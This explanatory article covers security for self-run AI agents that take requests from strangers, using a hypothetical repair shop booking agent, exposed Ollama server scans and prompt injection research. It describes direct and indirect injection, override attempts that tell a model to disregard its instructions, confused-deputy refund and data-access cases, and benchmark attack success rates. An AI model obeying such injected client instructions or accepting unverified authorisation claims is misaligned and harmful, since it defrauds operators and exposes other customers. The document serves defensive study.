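# Guardrails for self-run AI agents that take requests from strangers

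## What is an agent that strangers can send requests to?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out over several steps. The model itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary software prompts the model, carries out the action it chooses, such as searching a database or sending a message, and puts the result into the next prompt so that the model can choose again. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes this cycle in its guide to attacks on machine-learning systems and gives the example of software calling a function with inputs the model picked.

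Many agents, such as a programmer's coding assistant, work for the person who set them up. Others answer anyone who writes to them through a web page or messaging account. The operator of such an agent is the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and is responsible for it. A client is any person or program that sends it a request. The operator has no reason to trust a client who is a stranger, even though most strangers probably want something ordinary.

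*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reader can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, while an agent with access to an account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to undo. Under the paper's working definition, people check on an agent far less often than it acts, and the agent receives its goal from a human "principal", in the singular. A public agent, however, receives text from two people, the operator and the client, who don't have the same authority.

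A hypothetical bicycle repair shop runs a booking agent that anyone on the web can write to. The agent runs on the shop's own machine, which has one GPU (the type of chip that does a model's arithmetic). Its model has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes. The agent has five tools, which are operations the software performs when the model outputs a request: read the opening hours, read a booking, change a booking, issue a refund, and send an email.

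Researchers test agents on jobs much like this one. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a common test, τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a telecom company, a shop or an airline over several rounds of conversation, using tools to look up accounts and manage orders. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the airline version, which has fourteen tools, including ones for reading a reservation, changing its flights, cancelling it, and handing the customer over to a human. The repair shop's agent has no tool for handing customers over to a human.

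### One request, step by step

Suppose a client writes to ask whether the shop can move a repair from Thursday to Friday, and gives the booking number.

The software adds this message to the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. The context already contains the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which come before anything the client writes. The shop's system prompt might include the agent's job, the tone to take with customers, and a rule that refunds go only to people whose repair the shop itself cancelled. The context also contains a description of each tool, with its name and the fields to fill in. The model reads all of this as tokens, units of text ranging from a character or two to a whole word, and providers measure and bill use by the token.

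The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool "read a booking" and fills in the number. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The shop's software reads the tool call, fetches the record and appends it to the context.

The model then rereads everything, from the system prompt to the record it just received. It writes a second tool call to change the booking to Friday. The software makes the change and appends a confirmation. On the third pass, the model has no more tool calls to make, so it writes a reply to the client and the loop ends. Anthropic gives the rule as a short piece of program logic that runs the tool and continues the conversation as long as the model's response contains a tool call.

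So the one-sentence request took three passes through the model, each over a longer text than the last. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an explainer for software engineers, compares the process to a growing document. The client and the software each add text, and after each addition the model writes whatever continuation seems to fit best. Long runs use so much compute because the text keeps growing. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, counts six steps in each round, including two that only some agents take: fetching background documents from a database and reasoning in writing before choosing a tool.

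The client supplied the words, including the booking number, and the model picked the tools and filled in the fields. The software used the shop's own access to its records, and in the bare loop it would have done so for any well-formed tool call, no matter whose booking it was. A conventional program would have kept these inputs in separate places. An agent, as Wang and colleagues note, keeps them all in one context with only textual markers between them, and the model can't reliably distinguish which parts carry authority.

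A guardrail is any measure meant to keep an agent within what its operator allows. The operator can add one at several points in the loop, by inspecting messages before they enter the context, restricting the form messages may take, or checking the model's tool calls before they run. The refund rule in the system prompt is also a guardrail, but it limits the agent only as far as the model follows it.

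### Where the agent and the model run

The loop works the same way wherever its parts are, but different people may be running them.

A large provider can run the whole agent. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a product that works this way. The operator chooses a model, writes a system prompt, picks the tools and sends in messages, while Anthropic runs the loop, executes the built-in tools and stores the conversation history on its own servers. This is a hosted service, which is a model or agent that a large provider runs for many customers, with accounts, limits and monitoring for abuse.

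The operator can instead run the agent and rent only the model. The loop, the tools and the booking records are then on the operator's server. On each pass through the loop, the software sends the context to a provider, which returns the next piece of text. Anthropic also sells this kind of access to developers who want to build their own loop.

In a fully local setup, the agent and model both run on the operator's machine. This requires an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. One example is Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral AI, which is about the size of the repair shop's model. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Ministral 3 (8B)*, lists a permissive licence, support for tool calls and a context of up to 256,000 tokens. According to the company's download card, *Ministral 3 8B Instruct 2512 GGUF*, the model fits in 12 GB of GPU memory with its parameters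 stored at 8-bit precision, so it doesn't need unusual hardware. The documentation gives a higher range, 17 to 67 GB depending on precision, presumably because it leaves room for a very long context. Mistral also rents out the same model at $0.15 per million tokens, so the shop could switch from running it locally to renting it without changing models.

In practice people mix these. OpenClaw is a program for running an agent on one's own machine, and its guide *Local models* explains how to connect it to a provider's model, a local model, or both, with the local model taking over when the provider's fails. The guide warns that a local model which answers a short prompt well may still fail at a full agent task, because its context must also hold the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. Anthropic lets customers of its managed agents run the tools on infrastructure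 they control. The term "self-run server" covers any machine that the operator administers and the agent runs on, whether or not the model runs there too, as it does at the repair shop.

### What can go wrong when anyone can write

A client may write a message that makes the model ignore the shop's instructions and refund a repair the shop never cancelled.

A client may also use up the compute. The shop has one GPU, so a flood of messages or a single request that keeps the loop running for a long time leaves everyone else waiting.

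A client may also ask for something they have no right to, such as the details of another customer's booking, and get it if the agent has a tool for looking up bookings and nothing checks whose booking it is. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that most of its own agent's failures aren't exotic exploits but cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." OpenClaw's maintainers don't support sharing one agent among people who distrust each other, because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. The repair shop is sharing its agent in this way with anyone on the web.

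All three hazards have counterparts on the best-known list of security risks for language-model applications, which the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) updated in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, "excessive agency" (roughly, an agent with more power to act than its job requires) third, and "unbounded consumption" sixth. The ranking isn't a count of losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first for the third time despite relatively few recorded incidents.

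### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is direct or indirect, depending on where the hostile text enters. In direct prompt injection, a client's own message makes the model disregard the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Either kind can affect the wording of a reply, and *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) lists other things it can affect: which tool the model selects, what it puts in the tool's fields, and how it interprets the results of earlier tool calls.

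NIST distinguishes direct from indirect attacks by who the attacker is. In a direct attack it's the system's primary user, and in an indirect attack it's a third party, often with the primary user as the victim. *AgentVisor* (2026), a proposal for defending agents, makes the same distinction. In direct injection "the adversary acts as the user", while in indirect injection the user's request is harmless and the malicious content is in the retrieved text.

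For the repair shop, the main worry is the direct kind, where the client may be the attacker. The shop's agent doesn't browse the web, and it sends email but doesn't read any. Apart from clients' messages, the only outside text it's likely to read is what earlier customers typed into their bookings.

Much published research on agents assumes instead that the user can be trusted. *Trident* (2026), a recent design for agents that must act on emails and documents from outside, explicitly trusts the user and does not consider direct prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (2026) also assumes a benign user, with an adversary who controls only what the tools return, and calls this the standard setting for indirect injection. Wang and colleagues find that most work specifically on agents now concentrates on indirect injection, although the 37 attack papers they collected up to October 2025 include 17 on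 direct injection and 20 on indirect. They describe the direct ones as foundational studies. Their own account of how an agent works treats the user's prompt as trusted input.

This assumption is sensible for a personal assistant, because the person typing owns the mailbox and has little to gain from talking the assistant into emptying it. It fails for a public agent, and so do some protections that rely on it. In *Trident*, for example, a model writes the permissions for each task based on what the user asked for, within limits that an administrator set beforehand. If the user is a hostile client, the permissions will follow the hostile request, and only the administrator's limits will still protect the operator. So even if a protection works well against planted documents, the repair shop can't conclude much about how well it would work against the shop's own clients.

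A smaller body of work treats the client as the attacker. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) criticizes τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test above, because its simulated customers never try to get around the rules for personal gain, as real ones may. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test around such customers in *TACT-Bench*. A simulated client talks to a retailer's agent, sees only its replies, and tries to obtain something that the agent's written policy forbids, such as a refund sent to an unapproved destination. Each attempt is paired with at least one similar but honest request that the policy allows, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. An agent that refuses every request resists every attack but still does badly on the test, because it also refuses the honest ones.

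## How does running your own server change the exposure?

The repair shop's machine runs two programs that take requests over a network, the agent and the model server. The shop deliberately opens the agent to strangers. The model server loads the model, receives a context and returns the next piece of text, and only the agent needs to reach it. A stranger who can reach the model server directly bypasses the agent, including the shop's system prompt and any guardrail in the agent's software.

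An operator who runs their own model server can leave it open to the internet, a risk that renting the model avoids. This risk is fairly easy to measure, because anyone can scan the internet for open servers. It's harder to measure the effect of losing what a large provider does for its customers.

### How a local server becomes a public one

Most of the scans look for Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama listens at 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Changing one setting lets other machines connect. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), from LeakIX, a service that searches the internet for exposed systems, describes the typical case, in which someone changes the setting to use the model from a second computer and leaves it that way. On a rented server with a public address and no firewall, that change puts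 the model on the internet. A home router usually blocks incoming connections, so the owner normally has to open a port as well.

Ollama accepts only local connections by default. If the owner changes that, a stranger who can connect needs no password, because Ollama requires no authentication for its local interface. One version of the interface, which imitates Anthropic's, accepts a key but doesn't check it. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Ollama as public by default, which conflicts with Ollama's documentation.

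According to LeakIX, a stranger who gets in can run the models at the owner's expense and copy any custom ones. Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* adds that strangers can install and delete models, and it confirms through a test on a private installation that deletion needs no credentials. At the repair shop, a deletion would stop the booking agent until somebody reinstalled the model.

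Ollama's users have asked for built-in authentication since October 2023. Its founder turned down a working version in September 2024 and suggested putting a proxy in front of the server to check credentials before passing requests on. The founder wanted Ollama to stay a simple server because operators use many different kinds of authentication. LeakIX's count of 12,269 open servers doesn't prove its reply that "nobody does it", because the count leaves out operators who added a proxy or kept the default. I think LeakIX's historical argument is better. The database MongoDB also shipped without authentication, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases in January 2017, and the project eventually changed its defaults.

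The repair shop can avoid the problem by leaving the setting unchanged, because its agent and model run on the same machine. For operators who need remote access, *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a survey of network gateway devices, recommends a private network or a proxy with authentication.

### The 293-day scan

The most widely reported measurement is *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans and indexes the internet, recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

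Those hosts weren't all online at once. The scan detected 36% of them exactly once. Another 13%, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. The scan made 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day, so it detected at most that many hosts on an average day. This fits an earlier count of 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025, reported in Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025).

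Even the one-day figure probably includes many decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. More than half of the hosts were in one Amazon network, where over 70% ran 49 or more services. No host at Hetzner, the next-largest company, ran more than 26. After removing every host with more than 45 services, Censys had about 10,600 left. SentinelLABS describes no such filter for its count of 175,108.

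The machines in the scan look a lot like the repair shop's. Models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common size, found on 26% of hosts, and smaller ones were nearly as common. Most owners had compressed their models by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some precision. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 GB for its parameters at 16 bits and about 4 GB at 4 bits. Of the formats observed, 72% used 4 bits and 19% used 16. SentinelLABS worries that one flaw in how a popular format handles text could affect a large share of these servers at once, though it doesn't identify such a flaw.

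Both companies sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to prefer large numbers. Censys ends its study by recommending its product for finding exposed servers, but it also published the reasoning that cut its count in half.

### Can half of these servers run code?

SentinelLABS also reported that over 48% of the hosts advertised "tool calling", which its summary says lets them "execute code, access APIs, and interact with external systems". SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* repeated that roughly half of the hosts could do this. If so, a stranger could use those hosts to run code and reach other systems, as well as to query the model.

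The evidence was a list of capabilities that each host returned when the scanners queried it. Ollama's *Show model details* gives this list for a particular model and defines it as "List of supported features". The list shows whether the model can handle images, but not which programs, accounts or files the owner has connected.

According to Ollama's *Tool calling*, the caller sends tool descriptions with each message. Ollama returns any tool call to the caller, whose own code has to run it. Spring's *Function Calling*, a guide for programmers connecting other software to Ollama, also says that Ollama "does not call the function directly".

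The label can appear without any change to the model's parameters, because Ollama checks the model's template for references to tools. The template is the pattern that arranges messages and tool descriptions into one text. In a note on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a developer describes adding the label by editing the template.

The 48% is the share of hosts with a model that can write tool calls, whether or not the host can carry them out. Suppose a stranger reaches the repair shop's model server and gets the model to write a refund call. The server returns the call to the stranger, whose software has no access to the shop's payments. If the stranger gets the shop's agent to produce that call instead, the shop's own software receives it and may pay out. For refunds, the shop's public agent is therefore more dangerous than a model server exposed by accident.

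Some exposed systems can take actions. Benjamin Marr, an engineer at the security company Intruder, looked at platforms for building agents as well as bare model servers. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, he reports more than 90 open installations of Flowise, one of the agent-building platforms. One installation had tools for writing files and running code, and another held a large store of saved credentials. Flowise hid the credentials themselves, but Marr points out that a visitor might still use the tools that relied on them.

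Strangers can also get in through old bugs. About 1,000 of the 12,269 servers in the LeakIX count ran versions of Ollama with a known flaw that lets a stranger take over the server, whether or not the model supports tools.

### How many servers answer a stranger

A server can be reachable without being usable, for example because nobody has loaded a model on it, so several researchers have sent harmless test prompts to check. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 1,139 Ollama servers, and 214 of them responded. Censys tested the 10,600 servers it had found, and about 1,500 responded.

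Marr reports a higher figure, 31%. Marr collected host names from public records of web certificates, choosing names that suggested AI, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm". The search found about 2 million hosts, including more than 5,200 Ollama servers. Marr sent "Hello" to the servers that listed a model, and 1,652 replied.

Marr's 31% and Cisco's 18.8% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't support Marr's conclusion that the problem is getting worse. Cisco's figure is the share of open servers with a working model. According to Cisco, the servers that failed to answer were open too, but had no model running. Marr takes 31% to be the share of servers without authentication, and its sample contains only servers with telling names. The other 69% had already shown a stranger their list of models, so I wouldn't assume that a password protected them, and some may just have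 been slow to answer.

Marr's comparison between products is more useful. Only 24 of more than 12,000 installations (about 0.2%) of Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, lacked authentication. Both figures came from the same sampling method, so the gap probably has a lot to do with how each product is set up when people install it.

A later count, CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026), puts the number of exposed Ollama servers at 25,000 to 30,000 on 11 May 2026, based on Shodan and Censys.

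| Source | Date | How it found servers | Ollama servers | Answered a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | FOFA search engine | 155,423 | – |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Shodan search engine | 1,139 | 214 (18.8%) |
| Censys | September 2025 | One-day count, likely decoys removed | about 10,600 | about 1,500 (14%) |
| SentinelLABS | Published early 2026 | Total over 293 days | 175,108 | – |
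| LeakIX | February 2026 | Own scan | 12,269 | – |
| Marr | 2026 | Host names suggesting AI | over 5,200 | 1,652 (31%) |
| CyberDesserts | May 2026 | Shodan and Censys | 25,000–30,000 | – |

These counts differ too much in method to show a trend. I conclude only that any stranger can use at least several thousand model servers, and perhaps tens of thousands. None of the counts includes public agents like the repair shop's, which can be open to everyone while their model servers stay private.

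### What strangers do with an open server

Strangers can use an open model server as free computing power. SentinelLABS suggests that someone producing spam or phishing messages in bulk could send the work to other people's machines, leaving the owners to pay for the electricity. The scan recorded which servers were open but did not detect anyone doing this.

CyberDesserts ran a decoy that imitated exposed AI systems for 72 hours. Seven addresses running the same scanning software sent 75.7% of the traffic, trying a list of 491 paths on whichever ports they found open. Most break-in attempts targeted passwords, cloud credentials and configuration files, and almost nobody tried to use the model. The main exception sent 30 requests asking for a one-word reply, apparently to check whether a model was working. Three days at one decoy is a small sample, but analysts also judged the activity in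 a larger set of records, described in ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems*, to be mainly reconnaissance.

There is some evidence of theft. SecurityWeek mentions a Pillar Security report on an operation that hijacked more than 30 language models and made money from them. According to a second-hand account of Pillar's findings on the blog HackingPassion, the sellers charged 40 to 60% less than normal prices. That account doesn't show how much of the computing power came from small self-run servers.

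Moving Ollama off its usual port probably wouldn't have hidden much at the decoy, where 79.6% of the probes for AI-specific paths arrived on non-standard ports. The move is common advice, and Cisco recommends it to make Ollama harder to find. Searching for your own server on Shodan isn't a reliable check either, since Shodan had listed only one of the decoy's 13 services by the end of the 72 hours.

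### What a large provider does for its customers

According to SentinelLABS, providers of hosted models have security and fraud teams, rate limits, abuse detection, content filters and the power to cut off a customer, protections that open Ollama servers mostly lack. Ollama is a convenient comparison because it sells access to hosted models and also gives away the local program.

Ollama requires a key from an account for direct access to its hosted models, and the customer can revoke that key. An account doesn't prove who someone is, but it lets a provider block an abuser, who must then open another account. The repair shop would lose customers if it made people register just to ask about opening hours. It could send a code to the email address on a booking before changing the booking, but it would have to build that check itself.

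On the operator's own machine, Ollama handles one request per model at a time by default, queues up to 512 more and rejects the rest. This limit protects the server from overload, but one client can still fill the queue because the server doesn't identify who sent each request. A large provider can limit each account and spread a surge over many machines, whereas the shop has one GPU and can only make people wait or turn them away.

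A provider pays people to look for abuse. At the repair shop, the owner would have to look for it in the logs, and the model server may not have kept any. LeakIX notes that Ollama doesn't log requests by default.

Providers can also learn from an attack on one customer and update their filters for everyone, while the shop sees only attacks on itself. The shop could download a guard model, a separate model that screens messages, but that model would stay the same until somebody replaced it.

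I suspect this advantage is smaller for the repair shop than it sounds. Some providers don't keep the necessary data. Ollama, for example, doesn't store or log prompts and responses on its hosted service, so it can't collect past attacks from them. The abuse SentinelLABS mentions, which is spam, phishing, disinformation and network intrusion, also mostly harms outsiders. A client arguing for an undeserved refund looks much like any other customer with a complaint, and the provider's fraud team, which doesn't have the shop's repair records, would struggle to tell them apart.

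Self-run servers are more clearly worse off on security updates. Hou and colleagues argue that central platforms can patch efficiently, while thousands of small operators follow inconsistent practices. Ollama downloads its own updates on Mac and Windows, but on Linux, the usual system for servers, the owner has to run the installer again. Roughly 1,000 servers, about 8% of the LeakIX total, had the takeover flaw, which has been public since 2024. Marr sampled installations of another AI tool and found serious known flaws in more than 90%. When Marr checked again a week later, a new flaw had come out overnight and every installation was vulnerable, so even careful owners can fall behind.

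Finally, a provider can offer models far too large for the shop's GPU. The shop's 8-billion-parameter model may reschedule bookings well and still be easier than a larger model to trick into ignoring its instructions, although size alone doesn't determine that.

### What a small operator has in their favour

A small operator can reduce its exposure by letting its agent do less. The repair shop's agent has five tools and can access one shop's bookings. If the owner removed the refund tool and handled refunds by phone, no message could make the agent issue a refund. A large provider can't make that choice for its customers, because it doesn't know which tools they could do without.

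Running the model locally also limits the cost of a flood of requests. The shop has already bought its GPU, so heavy use slows the agent and raises the electricity bill somewhat. With a rented model, the provider can charge for each extra token.

However, the agent can still do harm outside the machine, because it can pay refunds and send emails, and those losses aren't limited to the price of a GPU. An intruder who takes over the server may also find passwords for other systems. LeakIX warns that Ollama installations in the cloud often run with full administrator rights and broad access to internal services. The loss stays within one machine only if that machine holds little else and has few ways to reach other systems.

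A bicycle repair shop is probably too small to interest a determined attacker. Hou and colleagues suggest that attackers can concentrate on a few places with many targets, and learning one shop's refund rules takes effort for a small reward. Being small is less protection against automated scanners, since the software that probed the CyberDesserts decoy tried the same list on every open port it found. SentinelLABS also thinks that the most attractive servers are those that stay online, which a booking agent must do to be useful.

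Some small operators are careful. Marr found many chatbots that companies had clearly built to answer customers on their websites, and judged that they "implemented sound guardrails". Marr doesn't describe how thoroughly they were tested, so this is only an impression, but it distinguishes people who meant to serve strangers from people who left a server open by mistake.

### When a self-run agent uses a rented model

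An operator can regain some of the provider's protections by running the agent itself and using a model hosted by the provider. The repair shop's software would send the shop's API key with each context, and any content filter at the provider could still examine the client's words. The shop would also get the provider's capacity, security updates, stronger models and rate limits, but the limits apply to the shop's whole account, so one busy client could use up the allowance for everyone.

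The provider's protections don't cover the tools, which still run on the shop's machine, so the provider can't stop the shop's software from changing the wrong person's booking.

The provider also can't know which clients the shop meant to authorise. The key identifies the repair shop, and a request looks the same whether it comes from a loyal customer or a thief. Some interfaces let the operator send more information. Anthropic's has a field for a user ID, which Ollama lists among the features missing from its own imitation of that interface. Filling in such a field could help a provider tell one client from another. But the right to move a particular booking depends on the shop's records, and perhaps on rules that the owner has never written down. The provider might see only a booking number and a confident claim to own it, with no way to check that claim.

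A misconfigured server can hide the stranger even more completely. Once an operator signs in to Ollama's hosted service, the local program adds the operator's credentials to requests for hosted models. If strangers can reach that program, their requests can go out under the operator's name. Marr found that 518 models on exposed servers were connections to commercial models, including ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Hosting the model elsewhere therefore gives little protection if strangers can use the operator's connection to it.

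The shared account also puts the shop's honest clients at risk. Providers can end access for customers who break their rules, and the customer here is the shop, so a stranger who used the agent to write phishing messages could get the whole booking service cut off.

Operators who keep a local model as a backup, as OpenClaw allows, should also check that important guardrails still work when the agent switches to it. During an outage, the agent keeps its tools and its access to the records but loses the provider's filters and perhaps a stronger model.

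## Why can a client's message override the operator's instructions?

The model receives the shop's system prompt and the client's message as one sequence of tokens, wherever it runs. The markers between the parts are also tokens, which the model processes like all the others. It uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. No step in this computation prevents the client's words from influencing the tool calls, and the agent needs that influence to make a booking.

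The operator's instructions usually take precedence because of training. Developers show the model many conversations in which the good reply follows the system prompt, and adjust the parameters to make such replies more probable. The model learns to favour the operator's instructions, but does so most dependably in situations that resemble the training examples, so a hostile client looks for situations that don't. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a competition for attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token counts towards the next one. In a successful injection, attention shifts from the system prompt to the attacker's text.

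### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in September 2022, compared it to SQL injection, an older weakness in websites. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A poorly written program builds each query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types database commands into the name field, the database may run them, because it receives a single string with nothing to mark which part came from the visitor.

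Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database fixes the query's structure before inserting the text as a value, so the text can't become a command, even if nobody recognises it as hostile.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison between the two dangerous because it leads security professionals to expect such a cure. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction the engine already makes. A language model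 makes no such distinction, because "there is only ever 'next token'".

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between SQL databases and language models to grammar. SQL has a formal grammar, which lets the database separate code from values before it runs anything. Ordinary language has no grammar that marks a sentence as an order or as information, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably produced a usable separation between the two. It also mentions the telephone network, which once carried control tones on the same channel as callers' voices, which let callers forge the tones. The industry eventually moved the signals to a separate channel.

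Researchers have also tried to give language models separate channels for instructions and data. David C sees these efforts, along with detectors and special training, as attempts to overlay the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He writes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection. His argument is about how current models work and doesn't rule out a different design. It implies that training can't guarantee attacks will fail, though they may still succeed only rarely.

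A known fix can also take years to spread. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after people first described them. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of these attacks in the 2010s.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than the person making a request and can be tricked into using it for them. An ordinary booking website could have this flaw. Its software can read every customer's record, and if it fetches the booking for any number a visitor supplies, the visitor can read other people's bookings without permission. The programmer can fix this by checking, before each lookup, that the booking belongs to the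 visitor.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A website's programmer can find the line of code where the software uses its authority and put a check there. A model has no such line, because it decides to call a tool in the same computation that reads the attacker's text. He therefore advises operators to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, mostly through fixed safeguards outside the model, and to assume that some risk will remain. In the worst case, the attacker can do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. He suggests that if an operator can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

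### A client's message is supposed to be an instruction

His main example of injection is a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction. That model could ignore every instruction in a CV and still do its job. The repair shop can't use this defence because its agent's job is to carry out clients' instructions, such as "Please move my repair to Friday."

Even with a perfect boundary between instructions and data, therefore, the client's message would count as instructions, and the model would still have to work out which instructions this client has the right to give. That often depends on facts outside the conversation. If a client falsely says that the shop cancelled their repair, a model that believes them will break the refund rule while trying to follow it.

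A model that gets better at following rules won't necessarily become more sceptical of what people tell it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that in Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

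Some protections don't examine the client's message. In many of its products, Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes, which inspect tool results for text that looks like a planted instruction, but a client's message isn't a tool result.

### The early attacks

In 2022, many attackers using prompt injection simply told the model to disregard its earlier instructions and do something else, and it often did. According to The Record, attackers used prompt injection to extract the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant.

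Developers have since trained models against attacks of this sort, and even fairly small models now resist most attacks in a fixed set. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a test in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, resisted 253 of 256 attempts at one long-known kind of prompt hijacking, a failure rate of 1.2%. The test puts the hostile text in the prompt itself, so it's closest to direct injection. However, a good score on a fixed test is only weak evidence about how a model will handle attacks that people write later.

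Attackers have also begun to automate their work. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 16 used hand-written templates, but 14 used algorithms that search automatically for text that works. Six of those methods need access to the model's parameters, which the provider of a hosted model keeps private. The repair shop's model is open-weight, so an attacker can download a copy and prepare on their own machine without sending the shop any messages.

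### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. Developers train the model on conversations in which a lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher-ranked one.

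The ranking failed to stop many attacks on older models. Narisetty and colleagues report results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on two collections of known indirect injection attacks that nobody had adapted to the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacks scored 0.68 on one collection and 0.75 on the other.

OpenAI has since automated the search for weaknesses. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained through self-play, in which it improves by competing against defending models. OpenAI uses it to find injections that work and to make its other models more robust before wide release. In August 2026 results given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks in OpenAI's indirect tests. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32%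 and 2.94% of the indirect attacks.

The direct figure is very low, and it's the kind that matters most to the repair shop, but it comes from OpenAI's own attacker. If OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol, the model was tested against the same attacker it was trained against, and a person with a different style of attack might succeed more often. TechRepublic also points out that the percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

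Ranking the operator's instructions above the client's helps only when the two conflict. If the shop's system prompt doesn't mention other people's bookings, a client who asks to move one isn't contradicting any instruction, so a model that always ranks the operator first could still comply.

### What current models score

OpenAI published newer figures in October. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol's robustness is 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection.

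Anthropic's injection figures all measure indirect injection. They include results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with model developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of both bodies. Gray Swan ran the tests, so the scores aren't government evaluations.

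On this benchmark, an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Both Google and Anthropic have newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models on 9 November. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which helps PromptArmor market itself as a security vendor.

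Small open-weight models have had much less testing. Narisetty and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of the repair shop's model, on their own hardware. Indirect attacks succeeded an average of 25.8% of the time over three runs with no added defence. Narisetty and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B a weak model. It dates from 2024, and a newer model of the same size may well do better.

| Model | Figures from | Kind of injection | Attack success rate |
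|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Indirect | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten, 63.0% at a hundred |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Direct | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Indirect | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | Indirect | 0.4% at one attempt, 3.6% at ten, 4.8% at fifteen |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Indirect | 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten, 1.0% at fifteen |
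| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September 2026 | Indirect | 9.2% at fifteen attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Direct | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Indirect | 2.87% |
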